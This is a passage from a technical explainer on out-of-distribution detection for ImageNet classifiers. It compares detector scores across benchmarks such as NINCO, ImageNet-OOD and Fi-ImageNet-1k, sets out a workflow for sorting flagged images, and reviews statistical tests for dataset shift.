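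Class difficulty depends on the network as well as the images. With the vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 2% of fire extinguishers and no gramophones. With a pretrained ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, it accepted 74% of the fire extinguishers and 88% of the gramophones. MSP on the same ConvNeXt accepted only 6% of the fire extinguishers and no gramophones, so the network contained the information needed to flag them.

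Averaging across classes can also hide where an improvement comes from. With the vision transformer, the maximum logit had an average FPR of 37.8%, compared with 51.9% for MSP. Most of that improvement came from classes that were already fairly easy, and on the hardest classes the maximum logit did about as badly as MSP.

### Blank images

To test how detectors handle problems such as a failed camera or a covered lens, Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 kinds of artificial image, including plain black, white and grey ones, coloured stripes, random noise and photographs with their pixels shuffled. They made 400 images of each kind and suggest that a detector fails the test for a kind if it accepts more than 10% of those images.

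Many detectors that do well on photographs fail these tests. ViM was the best detector on NINCO for a small pretrained ConvNeXt, with an average FPR of 37.4%, but it accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP on the same network accepted none. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks.

Many of these failures probably occur because single-colour images have short feature vectors, as Müller and Hein found. Cosine similarity to each class's average features ignores vector length, and it failed several tests on only seven of the 26 networks.

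Whether a detector passes depends on the network too. The Mahalanobis distance on the best vision transformer accepted almost none of the artificial images as in-distribution. Someone using a feature-based score can also catch blank images with a simple check for almost no variation in colour.

### Two clean test sets with different results

NINCO and ImageNet-OOD are both carefully checked, but the studies that introduced them reached different conclusions. Yang and colleagues found that no score beat MSP by even one point of AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. On NINCO, feature-based scores clearly beat MSP with some pretrained networks.

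The two studies used different networks, however. The 13 networks tested on ImageNet-OOD were trained only on ImageNet-1k. The closest match in the NINCO study is a ResNet-50 that was also trained only on ImageNet-1k. The table gives AUROC in percent for the scores that both studies tested.

| Score | ImageNet-OOD, 13 networks without pretraining | NINCO, ResNet-50 without pretraining | NINCO, pretrained vision transformer |
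| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 79.8 | 81.5 | 87.2 |
| Maximum logit | 80.5 | 81.5 | 92.5 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 81.2 | 92.7 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 81.3 | 94.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 75.8 | 95.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3 | 76.3 | 85.9 |
| ReAct | 63.4 | 64.6 | 92.5 |

Without pretraining, the maximum logit, energy and ViM are about as good as MSP on both test sets, and the other three alternatives are worse. With the pretrained transformer, five of the six alternatives beat MSP by at least five points.

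Some disagreement remains because the NINCO study included better scores. The relative Mahalanobis distance is one of them:

s(x) = −(min_c M_c(x) − M₀(x))

M_c is the Mahalanobis distance to class c, and M₀ is the distance to the centre of a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images. If an image is unusual in a way unrelated to its class, both distances rise and the effect partly cancels. This score raised AUROC on NINCO by 2 to 9 points for each of the 12 networks without pretraining. Yang and colleagues did not test it, so their result does not show that every feature-based score is useless without pretraining.

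### Does pretraining explain the difference?

The NINCO study includes several networks both with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21K. These are their average FPR@95 figures in percent.

| Network | MSP | Mahalanobis | ViM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vision transformer, no pretraining | 69.5 | 60.0 | 69.4 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained | 51.9 | 27.5 | 32.6 |
| BiT (a large ResNet), no pretraining | 78.8 | 83.5 | 73.5 |
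| BiT, pretrained | 67.8 | 50.0 | 40.7 |
| SwinV2, no pretraining | 69.9 | 63.9 | 66.5 |
| SwinV2, pretrained | 51.1 | 62.8 | 54.8 |

Pretraining improved MSP for all three networks, but it improved the feature-based scores even more for the vision transformer and BiT. For SwinV2, the Mahalanobis distance hardly improved, so it went from better than MSP to worse. The kind of pretraining also matters. An EfficientNet pretrained on a different collection of 300 million images was more accurate than the vision transformer, but its FPR with the Mahalanobis distance was 87.4%.

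Pretraining may have helped because ImageNet-21K has classes for many of the objects in NINCO, so the networks had already learned them. To check this, Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the 55 NINCO classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K to the nine that don't. With the vision transformer, replacing MSP with the Mahalanobis distance lowered FPR from 51.1% to 26.8% on the overlapping classes and from 56.5% to 31.7% on the others. The gain was almost the same, so pretraining seems to help even with objects that have no class in ImageNet-21K. But nine classes is a small sample, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

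The same concern is more serious for ImageNet-OOD, because a network pretrained on ImageNet-21K has probably trained on many of the test photographs with their correct labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues report results for EVA-02, which trained on ImageNet-21K labels, and for DINOv3, a very large network pretrained without labels. Their best FPR@95 figures were close on NINCO, at 16.9% for EVA-02 and 18.1% for DINOv3, but far apart on ImageNet-OOD, at 18.8% and 38.4%. Earlier exposure may not fully explain this gap, because DINOv3 also differs in having only its final layer trained on ImageNet-1k. Still, 18.8% is weak evidence of how well EVA-02 would detect objects it had never seen.

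### Does the absence of living things explain it?

More than half of NINCO's classes are organisms, but ImageNet-OOD contains none. If feature-based scores were mainly good at detecting unfamiliar species, they would look better on NINCO than on ImageNet-OOD.

For the pretrained vision transformer, FPR averaged over the 37 classes of living things was 54% for MSP and 25% for the Mahalanobis distance. Over the other 27 classes, it was 49% and 31%. The Mahalanobis distance therefore lowered FPR by 29 points for living things and 18 points for everything else. Leaving out living things would reduce its lead over MSP, but the lead would still be large.

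### Does a hidden difference in style explain it?

Yang and colleagues suspect that NINCO may contain a hidden covariate shift, because it has few classes and its photographs come from other sources. A detector could then score well by recognising a different kind of photograph. They had seen a similar problem on OpenImage-O, where ViM and other scores made gains that disappeared on ImageNet-OOD.

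If NINCO had the same weakness, ViM should beat MSP on both OpenImage-O and NINCO. Bitterwolf and colleagues report results on both sets for networks without pretraining. The table gives FPR@95 in percent, and the OpenImage-O figures come from samples of 400 images.

| Network | OpenImage-O, MSP | OpenImage-O, ViM | NINCO, MSP | NINCO, ViM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt | 62.7 | 37.2 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
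| BiT | 71.8 | 44.5 | 78.8 | 73.5 |
| XCiT (a transformer) | 59.0 | 43.0 | 72.7 | 64.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 62.3 | 64.8 | 72.4 | 78.6 |

For the first three networks, ViM's lead on OpenImage-O shrinks or vanishes on NINCO, which makes the NINCO results more like those on ImageNet-OOD. Contamination can't explain the difference, since under 5% of OpenImage-O's images show a known object. The objects in NINCO may be harder to tell from the known classes.

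Fi-ImageNet-1k offers a better test because its 655 images come from the ImageNet validation set, so they were collected in the same way as the in-distribution images. With a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1k, Rozumnyi and colleagues found an AUROC of 71.8% for both the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and the maximum logit, 71.4% for ViM and 61.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. With a pretrained vision transformer, the AUROC was 75.5% for MSP, 79.5% for ViM and 81.4% for the Mahalanobis distance.

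The pattern from NINCO appears again in images with almost no difference in source. The older scores gain nothing over MSP without pretraining, and the Mahalanobis distance gains about six points with pretraining. A difference in style may still have added to the gain on NINCO, which was nearly eight points with the same kind of transformer, but it cannot be the main cause. Most of the conflict between the two audits comes from the networks and scores each one tested.

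### The comparison in 2026

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 scores on Fi-ImageNet-1k and 14 other sets. They also cleaned the in-distribution test data by removing the 655 OOD images and the 980 ambiguous ones from the ImageNet validation set.

Earlier studies had counted all of these images as ID, so they penalized a detector for flagging a Denison barb. At the usual threshold, 655 of a perfect detector's 2,500 flags, more than a quarter, would be on images that really are OOD. Current detectors miss most of the 655, so the correction probably changes their results only slightly, but it would matter more for a better detector.

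The table shows their results for EVA-02, using the best of the 21 scores for each set and each measure.

| Test set | FPR@95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

With a well-chosen score, the same network accepts about one in six unfamiliar images on NINCO and about two in three on Fi-ImageNet-1k. These rates are also optimistic, because the score was chosen after seeing the results. A user has to choose one beforehand, and the best score was a version of the Mahalanobis distance on only some of these sets.

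EVA-02's AUROC is no worse on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on ImageNet-1K-OOD, but its FPR@95 is 17 points higher. Many images in Fi-ImageNet-1k seem to score below most in-distribution images, which raises AUROC, but above the lowest-scoring 5% of in-distribution images, so they count as false positives in FPR@95.

Using better networks has helped little on this set. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 30 classifiers with all 21 scores, and the lowest FPR@95 was 64.4%, from DINOv3 with a relative Mahalanobis distance computed on features scaled to length one. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped in all seven directly comparable pairs of networks, but only by 4.7 points on average. For the vision transformer, pretraining lowered the best FPR from 79.7% to 69.0%, compared with a drop from 57.1% to 27.5% on NINCO.

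### What Fi-ImageNet-1k can and cannot measure

The standard error of an FPR p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 655 images and an FPR of 65%, this is 1.9 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends nearly four points in each direction. This sampling error is far too small to explain the gap between this set and NINCO.

The leading detectors' scores are too close to rank them reliably. The difference between DINOv3's 64.4% and EVA-02's 65.0% is four images. On each of the eight main networks, the two best scores were within 2.8 points of each other. The lowest figure among hundreds of combinations is also likely to be partly due to luck.

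Unlike NINCO, the set is also too small to show which kinds of object are difficult for detectors. It has 522 different labels, so most of its objects appear in only one image.

How the images entered the set matters more than how many there are. ImageNet's original workers had accepted each one as an example of a known class, so the set consists of objects that had already misled people. More than half show close relatives of the class in their label. A detector's result on these images is useful to someone searching ImageNet itself, which contains them, but it poorly predicts how the detector would handle ordinary unfamiliar objects, such as a gramophone or a plate of food. NINCO is more representative of those objects.

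The classifiers may have learned some of the same mistakes, because the training images went through the same labelling process. Some tayras in the training set may also be labelled "weasel". A network trained on them would be right to treat a tayra as familiar, just as Balachandran's document classifier was right to treat memos as familiar. Rozumnyi and colleagues do not report searching the training set for such images, so we don't know how much of the 65% comes from this.

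### Which rankings survive cleaning

Cleaning the test sets changes how difficult they look. For EVA-02, the average of the best FPR@95 figures on the 11 older sets fell from 22.6% to 12.2% when Rozumnyi and colleagues used the cleaned samples from the NINCO study. The figure for SSB-easy fell from 30.0% to 7.3%, while the figure for ImageNet-O fell from 18.0% to 12.3%, so SSB-easy no longer looked harder than ImageNet-O. The new order of these two sets is uncertain because the cleaned sample of SSB-easy has only 151 images, but most of the errors on SSB-easy clearly came from known objects.

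The best score changed on seven of the 11 test sets after cleaning, for example from ViM to energy on SSB-hard. Some of these changes may be due to sampling, since the cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images. When Rozumnyi and colleagues drew random samples of 655 images from each full test set, the overall order of the 21 scores stayed nearly the same, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.95, but the order of the top few was less reliable.

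Bitterwolf and colleagues found larger changes when they compared the older contaminated sets with NINCO. For the pretrained vision transformer, ViM was the best score on the older sets, but the Mahalanobis distance was the best on NINCO, and the relative Mahalanobis distance rose from sixth place to second. Among networks using MSP, those pretrained with CLIP were the best on the older sets, but a ConvNeXt beat them on NINCO. NINCO also contains different objects from the older sets, so cleaning alone may not explain these changes.

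The advantage of the Mahalanobis family on suitable pretrained networks has held up best. These scores were the best choice for the vision transformer on NINCO, and cleaning reduced their error more than MSP's on all four older sets for which Bitterwolf and colleagues plotted its effect. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, a version of Mahalanobis was the best of the 21 scores for six of the eight main networks. The result depends on the version, however, and DINOv3 did worse with the plain Mahalanobis distance than with MSP, accepting 93.0% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images instead of 80.2%.

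## Sorting a batch of flagged ImageNet images, with numbers

Suppose someone runs a detector over the ImageNet validation set and sorts every image it flags. Nobody appears to have published a full sort like this, so the counts have to be calculated from published rates.

### How much of the pile is OOD

After Rozumnyi and colleagues removed the verified OOD images and the ambiguous ones, 48,365 in-distribution images remained. A threshold that accepts 95% of them flags the other 5%, about 2,418 images. In the same tests, EVA-02 with its best score flagged 35% of the 655 verified OOD images, or about 229. That makes about 2,647 flagged images, of which under 9% are OOD.

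Even a perfect detector would reach only 21% at this threshold, because it would still flag the same 2,418 ordinary images.

The other 426 OOD images are among the accepted images, where they make up about 0.9%. OOD images are roughly nine times as common in the flagged pile, but someone who sorts only that pile misses almost two thirds of them.

The share also depends on how common OOD images are in the batch. If π is the share of the batch that is OOD and d is the share of OOD images that the detector flags, then

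OOD share of the pile = πd / (πd + 0.05(1 − π))

The table applies this formula to the 35% detection rate and to the 83% that the same network reached on NINCO.

| OOD images in the batch | OOD share of the pile, 35% detected | OOD share of the pile, 83% detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7% | 14% |
| 1.3% (as in ImageNet) | 9% | 18% |
| 10% | 44% | 65% |

When 1% of the images are OOD, more than doubling the detection rate raises the share of flagged images that are OOD only from 7% to 14%. Having ten times as many OOD images raises it to 44%, even with the weaker detector. The same detector can therefore seem useless on a collection with few OOD images and quite good on one with many.

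Someone who wants a cleaner pile can limit the share of false flags directly. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that starts by comparing each new image with a reference set of n familiar ones:

p = (1 + number of reference images that score as low or lower) / (n + 1)

A small p means that few familiar images look as strange. To keep the average share of flags that are false to at most q when testing m images, the user sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and flags those k images. With 1,000 images and a limit of 10%, flagging 20 requires the twentieth-smallest p-value to be at most 20 × 0.1/1,000 = 0.002, so all 20 images must look stranger than about 99.8% of the reference set. Few of the OOD images hidden in ImageNet are likely to meet this threshold, since most of them don't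 fall in the strangest 5%.

The guarantee holds on average over many batches, not for each batch. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) develops bounds that hold at all thresholds simultaneously, so a user can choose a threshold after seeing the results. Under both methods, an outlier is an image from a different distribution than the reference set, so flagging a woollen cucumber from a craft website could count as correct even though the image shows a known class.

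### What the other flagged images show

Based on the counts from Volkov and colleagues, if the detector picked its 2,418 in-distribution images at random, we would expect about 1,440 with one known class and a correct label, 770 with several known classes and a correct label, and 210 with a wrong label. But the detector tends to give low scores to images that the classifier gets wrong. The images that all 66 of Guo's supervised classifiers got wrong are an extreme case.

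| What the image shows | Random ID images | Images all 66 classifiers got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong label | 9% | 61% |
| Right label, several known classes | 32% | 26% |
| Right label, one known class | 60% | 13% |

The mix of images a detector flags probably falls between the two columns. It should contain far fewer wrong labels than the right-hand column, because Guo selected images whose labels differed from the classifiers' predictions, while an outlier score doesn't use the label. The right-hand column also counts OOD images as wrong labels.

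Volkov and colleagues marked 410 of the 31,448 single-class images as renditions (such as toys and drawings) with no other special attribute. Even if the detector flagged all 410, they would make up less than a sixth of the 2,647 flagged images. Close-ups and odd camera angles may be more common, but ReImageNet doesn't label them.

### The order of checks

| Check | Evidence that settles it | What to do |
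| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupt or blank image | The file won't open, or its pixels hardly vary | Fetch the image again or discard it |
| Several known objects | A box and a class name for each object | Keep as ID and record every class |
| Wrong label | The labelled class is absent and another known class is present | Correct the label and keep as ID |
| Unusual view | The labelled class is present in a strange form that a written rule covers | Keep as ID and collect similar examples |
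| No known class | A specific name outside the 1,000 classes, and no known object anywhere | Remove from the ID set and consider a new class |
| Unresolved | The annotators can't agree or can't identify the object | Leave out of both groups and report the number |

The first and easiest check is for blank and broken images, which a short program can find. The program should run on the whole batch, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found that some detectors classify blank images as in-distribution. A black frame is OOD by definition because it contains no known object, but nobody can make a new class out of it.

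Reviewers look for several objects before checking the label because they can't call a label wrong until they have searched the whole picture for its object. In one barbershop photograph in ReImageNet, the television is visible only in a mirror. Running the classifier on a crop around each object can help, but the crops shouldn't be too tight. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91% on whole images to 58% on tight crops. It was 78% on a smaller set of crops that Volkov and colleagues widened as far as possible without touching another object's box. A person still has to confirm the results, since zooming in can also make a wrong label seem right.

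Once the annotator has listed the objects in an image, they can check the label mostly by seeing whether it is on the list. The list for the crowded desk includes "computer mouse", so that label is right but incomplete. "Saharan horned viper" is not on the list for the sidewinder, so that label needs correcting, ideally after a second person or a reliable source confirms the species. If an image shows several known classes but its label names none of them, as with the "pier", it stays in the ID set with a new list of labels.

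Almost any flagged image can be explained as an "unusual view", so that check comes after the label check. Someone who started with it might accept the "pier" as a strange picture of a pier. Guo's results are a reason not to start there, since few of the images that every classifier got wrong were just hard pictures of one correctly labelled object.

The type of oddity also matters. Renditions make classifiers less accurate, but nine of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested were more accurate than usual on crowds of five or more objects of one class, and seven were more accurate than usual on reflections. A crowd or a reflection is therefore a weak explanation for a flag. On images where people had to read text to identify the object, accuracy fell by 6.7 points for EfficientNetV2, which was trained on images and class labels, and rose by 6.9 points for SigLIP, which was trained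 on images and captions. These figures measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about outlier scores.

Checking that an image contains no known class takes the most work, but the earlier checks have already removed most of the flagged images. The Denison barb image remains because its file opens and it shows one fish, which is neither an electric ray in an odd pose nor any other known class. Identifying the species is enough to confirm that the image is OOD once annotators have checked the rest of the picture, following the protocol for verifying OOD images.

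That last search has to be more thorough than the search for several objects. ReImageNet's final rules let annotators skip tiny objects, like the minivan in one photograph of a balloon. Skipping the minivan does little harm there because the balloon already makes the image ID. But if the main object were unfamiliar, whether the image counted as ID would depend on the minivan.

If the detector flagged the 980 ambiguous validation images at the same rate as verified OOD images, it would add 343 of them to the pile. The OOD share could then be anywhere from 8%, if all 343 showed known classes, to 19%, if none did. Reporting the number of ambiguous images lets readers work out this range.

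Northcutt and colleagues' experts needed 67 seconds per image to check labels. At that rate, one pass through the 2,647 images would take about 49 hours, or 13 minutes for each OOD image in the batch. People with less time can sort a random sample. If 18 of 200 sampled images are OOD, the estimated share is 9%, plus or minus about four percentage points.

### Sorting images that have no label

A photograph from a camera in use has no label, so the annotator checks the classifier's prediction instead. After ruling out a blank image, the annotator looks for the predicted object. If it is there, the prediction is right and the flag was a false alarm, at least for someone who only wants to stop errors. If the image shows a different known object instead, the classifier made a mistake and the image may be useful for training. If it shows no known object, the annotator goes straight to the full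 check for an unfamiliar one.

"Unusual view" moves to the end, because anyone waiting for a decision needs to know whether the prediction is right before learning why the object looked strange. An unresolved image should count as a failed prediction, at least where mistakes have serious consequences.

A reverse image search is unlikely to find a private photograph, which also has no original label to suggest what the object resembles. The time, the place and the neighbouring frames can help instead. If many flags involve sidewinders and horned vipers, the training pictures of both are worth checking for wrong labels.

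### One odd image or a change in the whole stream

Even when nothing has changed, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images should flag about 50 in a batch of 1,000. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 7, so 55 flags are unremarkable. Ninety flags are almost six standard deviations above the average and indicate a change.

If new classes alone caused the increase, one can estimate how common they are:

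π = (0.09 − 0.05) / (d − 0.05)

By this estimate, new objects make up 13% of the stream if the detector catches 35% of them and 5% if it catches 83%. But a new camera, a dirty lens or a change in lighting could also produce 90 flags, in which case the estimate is invalid.

Sorting the 90 flagged images can distinguish between these explanations. If new classes are the cause, 43 to 47 of them should show unfamiliar objects, whichever detection rate is right. If the camera is the cause, nearly all 90 should show known objects.

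The margin of 7 holds only if the images are independent, which frames from a video are not. If the 1,000 images are 100 scenes with ten nearly identical frames each, the detector will tend to flag frames in groups of ten, and the standard deviation rises to about 22. Ninety flags would then be less than two standard deviations above the average, which is weak evidence of a change. Users should also measure the normal flag rate on their own stream, since it may already contain some unfamiliar objects.

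Counting flagged images can miss a change in the data. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2022) tested a ResNet-50 on a window of 1,000 images from ImageNet-O. At a threshold set to accept 90% of ordinary images, the acceptance rate did not reveal the change. At stricter thresholds it fell below the expected rate, and the gap was largest at the threshold set to accept about 40%. The new images were rarely among the strangest, but fewer of them than expected were among the most familiar.

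### Tests that compare two samples

A two-sample test checks for differences anywhere in the distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many such tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each test reduces every image in a reference sample and a new sample to a shorter list of numbers, then estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large between the samples.

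The best method overall used the classifier's softmax probabilities. For each class, it applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

Z = max_z |F_reference(z) − F_new(z)|

If 98% of the reference images but only 93% of the new ones have a "weasel" probability below 0.1, the gap at that cut-off is 0.05. Z is the largest such gap across all cut-offs. Testing many classes makes a false positive more likely, so the method divides the significance level by the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and an overall level of 5%, the result is significant only if at least one class has a p-value below 0.00005.

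The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead compares all the numbers together, using a function k that measures how similar two images are:

MMD² = average k(reference, reference) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(reference, new)

The statistic is close to zero when images resemble those in the other sample as much as those in their own. To get a p-value, one shuffles the images between the two samples many times and counts how often the shuffled statistic is at least as large as the original.

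The table shows how often the softmax method detected a change, averaged over shifts that included noise, rotation and the removal of a class.

| Share of images changed | 100 new images | 1,000 new images | 10,000 new images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

When only a tenth of the images had changed, even 10,000 images often weren't enough to detect the shift. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit this case better. The averages include some very mild shifts, so a clear shift would be easier to detect than average.

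Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that the softmax method also works on ImageNet when the whole window has changed. With a ResNet-50, it distinguished changed windows from unchanged ones with an AUROC of 89% for windows of 100 images and nearly 100% for windows of 1,000. Comparing the average MSP of the two samples gave only 77% and 88%. Their own method, which counts accepted images at ten different thresholds, did better with small windows and reached 95% with 50 images.

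### What a shift test can say about the cause

A significant result shows that the two samples differ, but not why they differ or whether the difference matters. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between MNIST's training and test sets, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The difference did not harm the classifier.

Comparing several tests can narrow down the cause of a dataset shift. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, found that tests on a classifier's outputs were best at detecting changes in how common each disease was, while tests on image features were better at detecting a change of scanner. With 250 mammography exams, the output test detected 25% of scanner changes, and tests on features from trained networks detected at least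 80%.

The procedure first tests for changes in both the classifier's outputs and the image features. If either test finds a change, the procedure estimates the new class proportions from the outputs, resamples the reference images to match, and compares the features again. If the difference disappears, the class proportions explain it. If it remains, the images look different, and another output test shows whether the proportions changed as well. With 500 images, the procedure correctly identified changes in proportions 85% of the time and changes of equipment 89% of the time.

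These tasks had between two and four classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a window of 1,000 images has about one image per class, far too few to estimate the proportions well. The procedure also cannot report that a new class has appeared. Resampling the known classes could not remove the difference in features that tubas would cause, so the procedure would probably report a change in appearance.

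*Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, without further assumptions, the share of a new class cannot be determined from unlabelled images alone, however many there are. Suppose 90% of a stream shows known classes and 10% shows tubas. The same images would also fit a stream with 45% known classes and a 55% "new class" that includes tubas and many objects that look exactly like the known ones.

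Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) prove in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* that the share has a unique value under certain conditions. The known classes must look the same as before, although their proportions may change. One sufficient further condition is that each known class has some images that could not come from any other class, known or new. A new camera that blurs images breaks the first condition, and a method that assumes weasels look the same as before may then count blurry ones as a new class.

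The most direct way to find the cause is to look at the images that differ most from the reference images. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell new images from reference images, then picked out those it classified as new with the most confidence. If many of these show tubas, the original classifier may need a tuba class. Blurred images of ordinary objects suggest a dirty lens that needs cleaning.

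Labelling the same images also shows whether the change is harmful. In a test with objects photographed from new angles, the shift was easy to detect, but the original classifier remained just as accurate.
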